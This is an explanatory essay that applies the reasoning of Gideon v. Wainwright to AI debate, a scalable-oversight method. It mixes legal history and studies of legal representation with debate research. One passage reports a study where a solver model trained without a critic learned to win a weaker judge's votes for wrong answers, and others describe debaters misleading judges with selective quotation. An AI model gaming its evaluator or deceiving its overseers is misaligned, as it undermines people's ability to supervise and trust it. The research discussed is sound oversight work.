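# Is an adversarial debate fair when only one side has a capable advocate? Gideon's argument for assigned counsel applied to AI debate

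## How an adversarial trial and an AI debate work

Courts in the United States, Britain, Canada and India use an adversary system, in which opposing parties investigate and present their own cases to a neutral decision-maker. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed a similar procedure called AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, who may know far less than either, decides which to believe. Courts have had much longer to learn what goes wrong when the two sides are unequal. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the US Supreme Court reasoned that a defendant too poor to hire a lawyer has no assurance of a fair trial unless the state supplies one. How far that reasoning applies to AI debate depends on how similar the two procedures are.

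### Who does what in a trial

In an adversary system, lawyers for each side look for witnesses and documents and build their own case before the trial begins. In court they question their own witnesses and cross-examine the other side's. The judge keeps order and decides which evidence the lawyers may use, and then the judge or a jury gives the verdict. The encyclopedia entry *Adversary System* lists a "relatively passive tribunal" among the system's features and notes that no neutral agency prepares its own case file. A fact that neither lawyer brings up therefore usually plays no part in the verdict.

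The U.S. Supreme Court enforced this passivity in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), a case about an immigration consultant. The appeals court had set aside her lawyer's arguments, invited three outside organisations to argue a constitutional question she had never raised, and decided the case in her favour on that ground. The Supreme Court unanimously vacated that decision. It held that a court should be a "neutral arbiter of matters the parties present", and that courts presume a party with a competent lawyer knows which facts and arguments to put forward. Judges do sometimes depart from this rule, and in criminal cases they have mostly done so to protect people who had no lawyer.

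In an inquisitorial system, a judge or magistrate directs the investigation and gathers the evidence. France, Italy, Germany and much of Latin America belong to this tradition. At a German criminal trial, the presiding judge decides which witnesses the court will hear and may call some whom neither side proposed. The lawyers suggest evidence, and they question witnesses after the judge has finished. Duke University's *Pathways to Justice* (2025) observes that this arrangement depends less on the lawyers' skill and resources but relies heavily on the judge's competence and impartiality. Most countries mix inquisitorial and adversarial methods. In American federal courts, for instance, an official compiles a report to help the judge decide the sentence.

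Defenders of the adversary system argue that a judge who runs the inquiry tends to settle on a theory early and stop looking, whereas a judge who must hear both sides keeps an open mind for longer. Critics doubt that two zealous partisans are a good way to find the truth, and say the system's protections mostly help people who can pay for a good lawyer. Supporters disagree about what to do when one advocate is much weaker. Some would let the judge step in. Others fear that an active judge would make the lawyers work less hard, and would rather replace the weak advocate with a better one.

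### The 2018 proposal

Researchers first proposed AI debate to address a problem in supervising AI models. Companies train language models partly on human ratings of their answers, which works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot do this, the training produces models that sound truthful but may not be. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let weaker supervisors judge the work of more capable AI systems.

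Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, ordered tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. A person cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge them. In the hardest cases, an answer has a flaw too subtle for any human reader to notice, even when it comes with an explanation. A second AI system could be trained to point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply to that criticism. Extending this exchange naturally leads to a debate that continues until the human has enough information to decide.

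In the proposed game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting an opponent's error pass. The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself and the verdicts serve as its reward. After training, the developers can take the model's opening answer and skip the debate.

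AI debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who lies will tend to lose to one who exposes the lie, and training should push both towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They did not claim to have shown this for human judges. They wrote that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and they gave several reasons why it might fail, including people's tendency to stick to their existing beliefs.

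In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google model to play both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic argued that it was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange by voting eight times. If six votes went to the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. When the team trained the solver without a critic, it learned to win votes for wrong solutions. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher, though the team had to cap the critic's word count. The team used an answer key only to measure the results, because the method is meant for tasks without one.

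Unlike a defence lawyer, the debaters in the 2018 design choose what to argue for, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters have more often assigned the sides, because they know the correct answer and want to see whether the judge can find it. In those experiments, the debater assigned the correct answer is called honest and the one assigned the wrong answer is called dishonest, regardless of motive.

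The judge has no stake in who wins. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which models debate using game theory, treats the judge as one of the game's settings, not as a player. Only the debaters receive payoffs, though a different judge may change which arguments win.

### A debate about a bridge

In an invented example, a town clerk has ten minutes to decide whether a 40-tonne lorry may cross an old bridge. The clerk is not an engineer, and the bridge's records are 900 pages long. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, have read all the records. Either may show the clerk a passage, and a program checks that the passage is in the records.

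Alice opens with yes and Bob with no. Alice shows a load test from 2019, in which the bridge carried 44 tonnes without damage, and the clerk leans towards yes. Bob then shows a 2023 inspection, made after a flood, that cut the limit to 30 tonnes, and the clerk switches to no. Alice produces a 2024 repair certificate stating that "the limit of 44 tonnes is restored", and the clerk switches back. Bob shows that the sentence ends with "on the north span", and he adds a plan showing that the road crosses both a north span and a south span. Alice has no reply, so the clerk decides against the lorry and Bob, the honest debater, wins.

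The clerk has read a few lines out of 900 pages and has not had to assess a load test. Irving and colleagues explain why so little work is needed by picturing all the points and counterpoints that bear on a question as a huge tree. A debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters choose their best move at every fork, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play one game and counting the score.

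A judge who sees only selected passages can be misled. Every passage Alice showed was genuine, but if the exchange had stopped at the repair certificate, the clerk would have sent the lorry across. The right verdict depended on Bob knowing where the sentence she quoted from the certificate ended.

### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues supported their hope with a theorem from complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take to solve. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can settle problems in the class P. If one AI system gives it a proposed solution to check, it can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found.

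In a debate, a second system, Bob, answers the first, Alice. Alice wins if she can make a statement x such that the judge rules for her whatever reply y Bob gives, which in symbols is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The theorem applies only when both debaters play optimally.

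Their example of counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can settle hard questions, and it works with small numbers. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. Bob challenges the total, so Alice has to split it between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so the second must be wrong, and Bob challenges it. Alice splits the three into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the two, and Alice says there is one prime in the pair 12 and 13 and one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob challenges the second pair, so Alice has to name the prime, and she says 15. The judge sees that 15 is three times five and gives Bob the win.

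Narrowing sixteen numbers to one took four halvings. Nobody could check all the numbers of up to a hundred binary digits one by one, but a hundred halvings would narrow them to one, and the judge would still only have to add a few figures and test that number.

Bob, however, has to know at every step which half contains the lie. If he points to the wrong half even once, Alice can tell the truth from there on and win with a false total. The theorem removes this danger by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, an assumption that later theorems about unequal debaters relax. Irving and colleagues called the complexity arguments "analogies only". These arguments establish that a weak judge need not be the limiting factor, provided that both debaters are good enough.

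### One advocate instead of two

Michael and colleagues tested what an opponent contributes by removing the opponent. In their protocol, called consultancy, a single AI system or human expert argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. They assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. This makes consultancy a deliberately harsh stand-in for ordinary training on human ratings, where a model may mislead its rater but is not instructed to. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

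*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in a situation very like consultancy. The person can question the chatbot, but no second system has an incentive to find its mistakes.

### The judge gap and the debater gap

Participants in a debate can differ in ability in two ways, which have different consequences. The judge gap is the difference between the debaters and the judge, and the debater gap is the difference between the two debaters.

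In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues set up a judge gap with no debater gap in the choice of models. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the human judges had no expertise in the scientific and technological topics under debate. Judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly, rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Other experimenters create the judge gap by withholding information. In the study by Michael and colleagues, both debaters had read a long science-fiction story, but the judge saw only the excerpts they quoted.

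In the bridge example, there would be a debater gap if Bob's copy of the records stopped at the end of 2023. The clerk and Alice would know exactly what they knew before. But if Alice quoted half a sentence from the repair certificate, Bob could not supply the other half, and the clerk would let the lorry cross. Irving and colleagues warned that a much stronger debater may get away with lies that the weaker one cannot expose. Their remedy was to run both debaters from the same trained model.

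AI debate was designed for judges who are less capable than the debaters (a judge gap), and its designers tried to keep the debaters equally capable (no debater gap). Both gaps occur in trials. Jurors without scientific training face a judge gap when they hear two well-prepared experts disagree about a DNA sample. A debater gap arises when a defendant with no lawyer faces a professional prosecutor, as Gideon did.

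## The argument for assigned counsel in Gideon v. Wainwright

Early on 3 June 1961, someone broke into the Bay Harbor Poolroom near Panama City, Florida, drank some beer, and took the coins from the jukebox and the cigarette machine. Later that morning, police arrested Clarence Earl Gideon in a bar where he had been paying for his drinks in change. Gideon was fifty, had left school after the eighth grade, and had several earlier convictions. Prosecutors charged him with breaking and entering with intent to commit petty larceny, a felony in Florida.

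When the trial opened on 4 August, Gideon said he was not ready because he had no lawyer, and he asked the court to appoint one. Judge Robert McCrary refused, explaining that Florida law let him appoint a lawyer only when the defendant could face the death penalty. Gideon replied that the US Supreme Court "says I am entitled to be represented by Counsel". In 1961 he was mistaken, and he had to defend himself.

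### The two trials

In *The Gideon Trials*, Bruce Jacob (2014) compared the transcripts of this trial and the retrial two years later. Jacob had argued for Florida in the Supreme Court, and he later became a friend of Fred Turner, Gideon's lawyer at the retrial.

The prosecution's main witness was Henry Cook, who said he had looked through the poolroom's front window and seen Gideon by the cigarette machine. He said he then watched Gideon, who had bulging pockets and a pint of wine, walk up the alley to a telephone booth. Gideon's cross-examination mostly gave Cook a chance to repeat this. When Gideon asked whether it had been dark, Cook answered that he had needed to go up to the glass, "but I seen you".

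Gideon then called witnesses who hurt his case. Irene Rhodes, a neighbour, confirmed that he had come out of the alley and that she had picked up a bottle of wine beside the booth. He also asked his taxi driver and his landlady to confirm that he had not been drunk. Jacob points out that drunkenness could be a defence in Florida at the time, because the charge required a specific intent to steal. Gideon was therefore undermining a defence he did not know he had. The jury found him guilty, and McCrary sentenced him to five years in prison.

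From prison, Gideon petitioned the Florida Supreme Court, which turned him down. He then petitioned the US Supreme Court, which took the case and appointed a lawyer to argue it for him. On 18 March 1963 the Court ruled that Florida should have given him a lawyer at his trial. Florida tried him again that August, with the same judge, prosecutor and main witness. This time the judge, McCrary, appointed Turner, the lawyer Gideon had asked for.

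Turner did much of his work before the trial. He interviewed the witnesses and picked pears with Cook's mother to learn more about her son. He removed two prospective jurors, a teetotaller and a man who Turner thought assumed that anyone the police arrested was guilty. In court he questioned Cook about the signs in the poolroom window and the paint covering its lower part. He called a grocer, who testified that soon after the break-in Cook had said only that the man looked like Gideon. The prosecution brought out that Gideon had asked the taxi driver not to tell anyone about seeing him. Turner got the driver to add that Gideon had made the same request on earlier rides, apparently because of trouble with his wife.

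Turner also suggested a different culprit to the jury. A police officer had testified, probably by mistake, that twelve bottles of Coke were missing from the poolroom. Turner argued that Cook and his friends, on their way home from an all-night dance, had taken the drinks away in their car, with Cook as the lookout. He saved this theory for his closing speech, when the prosecution could no longer call witnesses to answer it. The jury acquitted Gideon in less than an hour.

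### Four premises and a conclusion

Justice Hugo Black wrote the opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963). He did not number his steps, but his case for assigned counsel, meaning a lawyer whom the court or state provides for a party who cannot afford one, rests on four premises:

1. The tribunal depends on what the parties present.
2. A layman cannot present his case adequately.
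3. The opponent has a skilled advocate.
4. A neutral judge cannot make good the lack.

Black concluded that a poor defendant "cannot be assured a fair trial unless counsel is provided for him".

Black limited his argument to "our adversary system of criminal justice", in which the court depends on the parties to present the evidence. He did not elaborate on the phrase, but he allowed that a right to counsel might not be essential to a fair trial in some other countries. Evidence that the defendant fails to find may still come out under an inquisitorial system such as Germany's, but it probably would not in Florida.

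Justice Black described the layman's difficulties by quoting *Powell v. Alabama* (1932), in which the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the death sentences of seven young Black men. Alabama had tried them for rape within days of charging them, with lawyers appointed in little more than name. Justice George Sutherland wrote that even an intelligent and educated layman usually cannot tell whether a charge is legally sound and does not know the rules of evidence. He may lack the skill "adequately to prepare his defense, even though he have a perfect one". A simpler procedure would remove the handicaps that come from the law's own rules. But Sutherland's last point, that an innocent man may be convicted because he "does not know how to establish his innocence", would apply under almost any rules.

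Black showed that the opponent is skilled by noting that governments everywhere hire lawyers to prosecute, so that a poor man must "face his accusers without a lawyer to assist him". The passage from *Powell* does not mention the prosecutor's skill, and a layman might struggle even against another amateur. Against a skilled prosecutor, he is worse off because the errors tend to favor the prosecution. The prosecutor presents the evidence against him in good order, but the jury may never hear the evidence in his favor.

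Black said least about why a judge cannot make up for the lack of a defence lawyer. He mentioned "impartial tribunals" and quoted Sutherland's view in *Powell* that a defendant needs "the guiding hand of counsel at every step in the proceedings against him". Many of those steps, such as looking for witnesses, happen before a judge hears anything. Elsewhere in *Powell*, the U.S. Supreme Court had said directly that a judge cannot do defence counsel's work.

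Gideon's first trial bears this out. Judge McCrary told a reporter 25 years later that before 1963 poor defendants "kind of had the judge for their lawyer". He asked the jurors a few questions on Gideon's behalf. But when Gideon asked the poolroom's owner whether he ever left the building open, McCrary stopped him and said the question was irrelevant. Jacob explains that it was relevant because Gideon's defence was that he had walked in through an open door and so had not broken in. McCrary also never told the jury that it could convict Gideon of a lesser offence.

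### What Black argued and what he asserted

Black wrote that his conclusion "seems to us to be an obvious truth." He supported it with one kind of evidence, how people behave when they can afford a lawyer. Governments spend large sums on prosecutors, and nearly all defendants with money hire the best lawyer they can get. Black took this as a sign of a widespread belief that lawyers in criminal courts are "necessities, not luxuries".

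This shows that people think lawyers help them win, but not that lawyers make verdicts more accurate, since a guilty defendant has as much reason as an innocent one to hire a good lawyer. Each side may even need a lawyer only because the other has one, and the verdict may be the same with two equally skilled lawyers as with none.

Black's argument need not depend on how accurate trials are when both sides have lawyers. If a lawyer helps whichever side has one, a trial with a lawyer on only one side favors that side. He cited no figures on how large this advantage is or how often it changes a verdict, so his evidence cannot show either.

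Black also argued from equality. He wrote that American law aims at trials in which "every defendant stands equal before the law", and that this is impossible if only the rich have lawyers. That would be a reason to provide lawyers even if they had no effect on accuracy. But the designers of AI debate want correct answers and have no duty to treat the debaters equally, so Black's reasoning applies to AI debate, if at all, only through his claim about reliability.

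### Why "cannot be assured" matters

Black's claim was about the procedure. A trial like Gideon's, with no defence lawyer, may well end in the right verdict, but it gives too little reason to be confident that the verdict is right. Black did not say that Gideon was innocent, and he accepted that Gideon had defended himself "about as well as could be expected from a layman".

In an invented example, two innocent men stand trial for theft without lawyers. The first was in hospital on the day of the crime, and everybody in town knows it. The second was in a shop forty miles away, but the only proof is a receipt in the shop's files, which he does not think to look for. The jury acquits the first man and convicts the second. A higher court that reads both transcripts will see a weak case against the first man and a strong case against the second, because the second transcript does not mention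 the receipt.

The procedure worked for one of these men and failed the other, but nobody can tell from the transcripts which is which. This also helps explain how Black could move from *Powell*, where Sutherland wrote that the right to be heard would be worth little without counsel "in many cases", to a rule for every poor defendant charged with a serious crime. If many trials without counsel go wrong and the courts cannot pick them out, they cannot provide a lawyer only in the bad cases.

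### The case-by-case rule

For the 21 years before *Gideon*, the Supreme Court had assumed that courts could identify the cases in which a defendant needed a lawyer for a fair trial. This case-by-case rule came from *Betts v. Brady* (1942). Betts was an unemployed farm hand charged with robbery in Maryland. The trial judge refused him a lawyer because the county provided lawyers only in murder and rape cases. Betts questioned the witnesses himself and called several to support an alibi. The judge, sitting without a jury, found him guilty and sentenced him to eight years in prison.

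The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. It ruled that a state had to provide a lawyer only if, given all the facts of the case, the trial would be fundamentally unfair without one. Judges later used the term "special circumstances" for facts that made a lawyer necessary, such as a complicated charge or a defendant who was very young, had little education or did not understand English.

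The majority gave several reasons for deciding case by case. It surveyed state constitutions and laws and concluded that most states treated providing lawyers as a policy choice, not a requirement of a fair trial. It considered Betts's trial simple, since the only issue was whether to believe the prosecution's witnesses or his. Betts was 43, of ordinary intelligence, and had been in a criminal court before. The majority also thought a judge sitting without a jury could more easily control the proceedings and see that justice was done. Finally, it feared that a general rule might require lawyers in traffic court and even in civil disputes over property.

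In terms of the four premises, the majority thought that some laymen can present their case adequately and that some judges can make up for the lack of a lawyer. Both claims are plausible. The survey of state law supported the majority less clearly. In dissent, Black reviewed the same material and listed 35 states that provided lawyers on request to poor defendants in non-capital cases. The majority answered that a state may choose to provide something without regarding it as essential to fairness.

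Black's dissent also makes what is probably the best argument for a general rule. He wrote that when a court has denied a defendant counsel, nobody can conclude "with any satisfactory degree of certainty" that the defendant's case was properly presented. To apply the case-by-case rule, a higher court has to judge a trial from its record, which the defendant's lack of skill has already shaped. A reader of the transcript of Gideon's first trial would see him trying to prove that he was sober, and would have little reason to suspect that drunkenness might have been a defence. Black did not repeat this argument in 1963.

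The rule also worked badly in practice. It required trial judges to ask whether special circumstances existed, and Jacob found that McCrary did not routinely do so. Two lawyers who practised before McCrary doubted that he knew much about *Betts*. He would also have had trouble complying with it, because his circuit had only two experienced criminal trial lawyers and no money to pay them except in capital cases.

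If the trial judge did not ask, the defendant had to raise the matter himself. The Florida Supreme Court's *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), issued after the case returned to the state, notes that Gideon's original petition did not allege that he was unable to defend himself adequately. He had said only that he was poor, had asked for a lawyer and had not been given one. To benefit from *Betts*, a defendant without a lawyer had to know which legal grounds entitled him to one.

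By 1963 the Supreme Court had nearly stopped applying the *Betts* rule as written. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in a separate opinion that he could find no recent case in which the Court had held that special circumstances were absent (FindLaw, 2024). Many state courts had not noticed the change. Harlan thought it unhealthy to keep a rule that the Court honoured "only with lip service". Twenty-two states asked the Court to overrule *Betts*, and only two supported Florida in defending it.

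Black instead reasoned that *Betts* had been "an abrupt break" with the Court's earlier decisions, above all *Powell*, and that the Court was now returning to them. Harlan disagreed, as did the law professor Jerold Israel (1971) in *Gideon v. Wainwright*, an essay on how the Court overrules its own decisions. Israel pointed out that Sutherland's opinion in *Powell* had repeatedly tied the duty to appoint a lawyer to defendants who were illiterate or otherwise incapable, so *Powell* could have led to the rule in either *Betts* or *Gideon*.

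Israel thought Black should have relied on decisions after *Betts*, in which the Court had held that a defendant who can afford a lawyer may always bring one, without having to show that the trial would otherwise be unfair. If the purpose of that right is to make verdicts reliable, it is hard to see why a poor defendant should have to show more, since being poor does not reduce a person's need for a lawyer. Israel considered the objection that the right to hire a lawyer might instead rest on respect for a person's choice of how to defend himself, which would not oblige the state to pay for one. He concluded that the Court's later decisions had probably rested on reliability.

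The majority's fear of a rule without limits has not come true. In *Argersinger v. Hamlin* (1972), the Supreme Court extended the right to minor offences that can lead to imprisonment. But people facing eviction or deportation have no right to assigned counsel under *Gideon*, even though their cases may be as hard for a layman to argue.

### What the acquittal is evidence of

Jacob writes that Gideon's case "certainly proves that having an effective lawyer makes a huge difference". The two trials are unusually comparable because they had the same charge, judge, prosecutor and main witness. But the lawyer was not the only change. The second trial also had a new jury, and Gideon testified this time. The prosecution did not call Irene Rhodes, who could have confirmed that Gideon came out of the alley and that there was wine by the telephone booth, and neither Turner nor Jacob could understand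 why. The officer's remark about the Coke was also luck.

Gideon's retrial is famous partly because the verdict changed, and there is little to compare it with. Jacob reports that about 1,200 Florida prisoners went free after the ruling without a retrial because witnesses had died or moved away.

Even if Turner's work caused the acquittal, it may not have made the verdict more accurate. After the first trial, Gideon told a probation officer that he had found the back door open and taken the items, and that he was guilty only of petty larceny. The second jury never heard this. Jacob concludes that Gideon very probably committed the crime. He also infers that Turner thought so, because Turner advised Gideon to accept a plea bargain. That inference is weaker, because the prosecution had offered to release Gideon for time served, and an innocent man tired of prison might sensibly have accepted.

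Turner's most damaging attack on Cook also rested on a mistake. At the first trial, Gideon had asked Cook if he had ever been convicted of a felony, and Cook had said no. When Turner asked the same question, Cook replied that he had once stolen a car and been put on probation. Turner then had Cook confirm to the jury that he had answered no under oath two years earlier. Cook's first answer had been correct. He was seventeen at the time of the theft and the case went to a juvenile court, whose findings are not felony convictions.

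Turner did not know this, and neither did the prosecutors until Cook mentioned a juvenile judge. The prosecutor then tried to bring the point out, but Turner objected and McCrary upheld the objection. The jurors may well have begun deliberations believing that the main witness had lied under oath.

The acquittal is therefore poor evidence that a defence lawyer makes a trial more accurate. The two trials are better evidence for two of the premises. In both, the jury decided on what the parties managed to put before it, and the judge did not supply what was missing, even when someone had already stated the correction in his courtroom. At the second trial, the State of Florida failed to present its case even though it had two lawyers.

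## Court evidence on how much a lawyer changes the result

Gideon's two trials are a single case, but researchers have since compared hundreds or thousands of cases at a time. They found that having a lawyer, or a better one, changed the result a great deal in some courts, but they could find no difference in others.

### Why comparing court files misleads

The obvious way to measure a lawyer's effect is to compare court files for people who had a lawyer with files for people who did not, but this produces some odd results. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) reviewed dozens of such studies. Seven of those on juvenile courts concluded that giving a child a lawyer makes the court more likely to lock the child up or remove the child from home. Erica Hashimoto's *Defending the Right of Self-Representation* (2007) reported that state courts convicted adult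 felony defendants who represented themselves no more often than those who had lawyers.

The lawyers may have caused little of either result. American courts cannot lock up a child for long unless the child has had a lawyer or waived the right to one, so a judge who already expects to order custody has a reason to appoint a lawyer. Adults who choose to defend themselves may face weaker evidence than other defendants, or be unusually capable. Hashimoto's comparison therefore does not show that a typical defendant would do as well without a lawyer.

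This problem, called selection, arises because people with lawyers differ from people without them in ways that also affect the result. Court files do not record most of those differences. Several of the juvenile studies adjusted for the seriousness of the offence and the child's earlier record, and still found the odd result. Many studies also count only the cases that reached a hearing, although a lawyer may affect whether a case settles or whether the client turns up.

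A lottery avoids the problem because, if chance decides who gets a lawyer, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Legal aid offices already turn people away, so a lottery need not reduce the number they help. In the Proof Over Precedent podcast episode *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases*, a researcher describes using this argument to persuade a programme in Memphis, where thousands of tenants faced eviction each month.

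### Stronger and weaker defence lawyers in Philadelphia

Since 1993, Philadelphia has assigned lawyers almost at random to murder defendants who cannot afford one. A clerk enters the defendants in a log book, and every fifth defendant goes to the public defender's office. Judges appoint private lawyers for the other four. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used this rule to compare 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

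All of these defendants had a lawyer, so the study concerns weak advocates rather than missing ones. The public defenders earned salaries, worked in pairs with investigators, and could hire experts without asking a judge. Most of the private lawyers worked alone and received a flat fee of $2,000 to prepare a case that went to trial. In federal murder cases where prosecutors could have sought the death penalty but did not, lawyers spent a median of 436 hours preparing. A Philadelphia lawyer who spent that long preparing for the flat fee would have earned less than $5 an hour.

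Of the defendants whom the clerk first assigned to private lawyers, 26.2% received life sentences, compared with 19.5% of those first assigned to public defenders. That gap of 6.7 percentage points understates the difference between the lawyers, because many defendants changed lawyers. Some found the money to hire their own, and the public defenders had to give up cases in which they had a conflict of interest, such as having once represented a witness. Public defenders ended up representing 59.2% of the defendants first assigned to them and 15.5% of the rest.

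To correct for this, Anderson and Heaton divided the gap in life sentences (6.7 points) by the gap in representation (43.7 points), which gives about 15 points. This method, called instrumental variables, assumes that the log book affects a sentence only through which lawyer the defendant has. When they also adjusted for the charges and the defendant's record, they estimated that a public defender cut the chance of a life sentence by 16 points, or 62%, and the expected time in prison by 24%. An ordinary comparison of defendants by the lawyer they ended up with found a reduction of only 5 points in life sentences, because selection hid most of the effect.

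The evidence on guilt is weaker. Anderson and Heaton report that public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19%, or 11 percentage points. But before they adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, the estimate was 5 points and could easily have been due to chance. The 11-point estimate is also not statistically significant after they correct for testing many outcomes. About 80% of defendants in both groups were found guilty of at least one charge.

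Much of the public defenders' advantage may have come from plea bargaining. Their clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, and it seems they often pleaded to a lesser charge. Lawyers and judges told Anderson and Heaton that public defenders spent more time with clients and so found it easier to persuade them to take a good offer. They also said the fee schedule rewarded private lawyers for going to trial. AI debate has no plea bargaining, so this part of the effect has no obvious counterpart there.

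The size of the effect also varies between places. Anderson and Heaton estimate that Philadelphia's public defenders shortened the average sentence by 31%. They cite a study by Radha Iyengar that found a 16% reduction in federal courts, where appointed private lawyers earn an hourly wage. David Abrams and Albert Yoon used random assignment within a Nevada public defender's office and found that each extra year of a lawyer's experience was associated with a sentence about 1.7% shorter.

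### Tenants with and without a lawyer in New York

Because of *Gideon*, researchers cannot leave felony defendants without a lawyer as an experiment. Experiments on having no lawyer therefore come mostly from civil courts, where the ruling does not apply. One survey estimated that 98% of landlords and 12% of tenants had a lawyer in New York's Housing Court in the early 1990s. Like Gideon, most of these tenants had no lawyer and faced an opponent who did, but they stood to lose their homes rather than their liberty.

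*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment run in New York City's Housing Court in 1993 and 1994. Project staff approached poor tenants waiting in line to answer claims for unpaid rent. After a legal aid lawyer interviewed a tenant, a research assistant handed over a numbered envelope with an instruction either to provide a lawyer or to send the tenant back to the line. The study followed 134 tenants in each group.

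The court gave judgment against 52% of the tenants who weren't offered legal help and 32% of those who were. Only 56% of the tenants with an offer got a lawyer, because the project had first planned to give some of them only advice or a paralegal's help, and then handled those cases inconsistently. Among the tenants without an offer, 4% found a lawyer on their own. After adjusting for these differences between who was offered help and who had a lawyer, Seron and colleagues estimated that 22% of tenants with a lawyer had judgments against them, compared with 51% of those without.

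Some of this effect may come from getting tenants to court rather than from better argument. Among tenants not offered a lawyer, 28% defaulted or failed to appear, compared with 16% of those offered one. If most of the absent tenants lost automatically, the difference in attendance could account for up to 12 of the 20 points between the groups. That part of the effect would not apply to AI debate, because the debaters always take part.

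The study's design could have biased the result in either direction. The legal aid lawyers chose cases in which they thought a lawyer would help, which probably made the effect larger than it would be for tenants in general. But most of the volunteer lawyers came from corporate firms and had to learn housing law as they went, and the court sent all the cases to three judges known for being fair and willing to help people without lawyers. Both of these probably made the effect smaller.

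New York later began offering free lawyers to poor tenants on a much larger scale. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* (Cassidy and Currie, 2022) estimates the programme's effect from its gradual roll-out between 2016 and 2019. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to lose possession of their homes and owed smaller sums when they lost. This suggests that the earlier result was not peculiar to a small pilot. The evidence is weaker than evidence from a lottery, because other things may have changed in the same neighbourhoods as the programme arrived.

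### Where an offer of a lawyer made little difference

Greiner and Pattanayak ran an experiment with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where supervised law students represented people in Massachusetts in appeals over unemployment benefits. Between 2008 and 2010, a lottery decided which of 207 callers the Bureau would offer to represent. Callers who received an offer won 76% of the time, compared with 72% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. In the researchers' preferred estimate, the effect of an offer on the chance of winning was between a 6-point decrease and a 9-point increase. The offer also delayed the decision by about two weeks, which matters to people waiting for benefits.

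An earlier study of court files from the same system concluded that having a lawyer raised a claimant's chance of winning by 19% to 24%. This does not strictly contradict Greiner and Pattanayak's result, because they measured the effect of being offered a lawyer by one office. More than 90% of the callers who received an offer had a representative, but so did about 39% of those who did not, because they had found help elsewhere.

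Greiner and Pattanayak refused to compare everyone who had a lawyer with everyone who did not, because ignoring the lottery would bring selection back in. They suspected that callers who kept looking for a lawyer after the Bureau turned them down were "Go-Getters", with more energy and persistence than the rest, and that the same qualities help people win appeals. When they tried to estimate the effect of actually having a lawyer, the range ran from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 23, which is too wide to be useful.

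The experiment shows that this office's offers probably made no large difference to the people who called it, not that lawyers make no difference in these hearings. The callers may have needed less help than most claimants. Among callers without an offer who were appealing a refusal of benefits, 65% won, compared with 47% of such claimants across the state.

Another possible explanation is that the procedure in these hearings is partly inquisitorial. The judge questions the witnesses first, and an official has already collected the relevant documents, so a claimant who does not know what to ask may lose little by it. This explanation bears directly on Black's fourth premise, that a neutral judge cannot make up for the lack of a lawyer.

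Two trials in Massachusetts eviction cases had different results. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports on a trial in a Housing Court, where a lottery decided which tenants were offered full representation and which got only limited help. The trial covered 184 cases, according to J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*. The offer had no statistically significant effect on whether tenants kept their homes. In a companion trial in a district court, about two-thirds of tenants who were offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others.

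The two trials differed in both their courts and their legal aid programmes. *Randomized Evaluation*, a set of slides on both trials by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, says that the Housing Court sent the parties straight to a specialist who pressed them to settle and could investigate the dispute. The legal aid programme in the district court sought out tenants early and screened them, and its lawyers were confrontational. Because the trials were small and differed in so many ways, nobody can tell which differences mattered.

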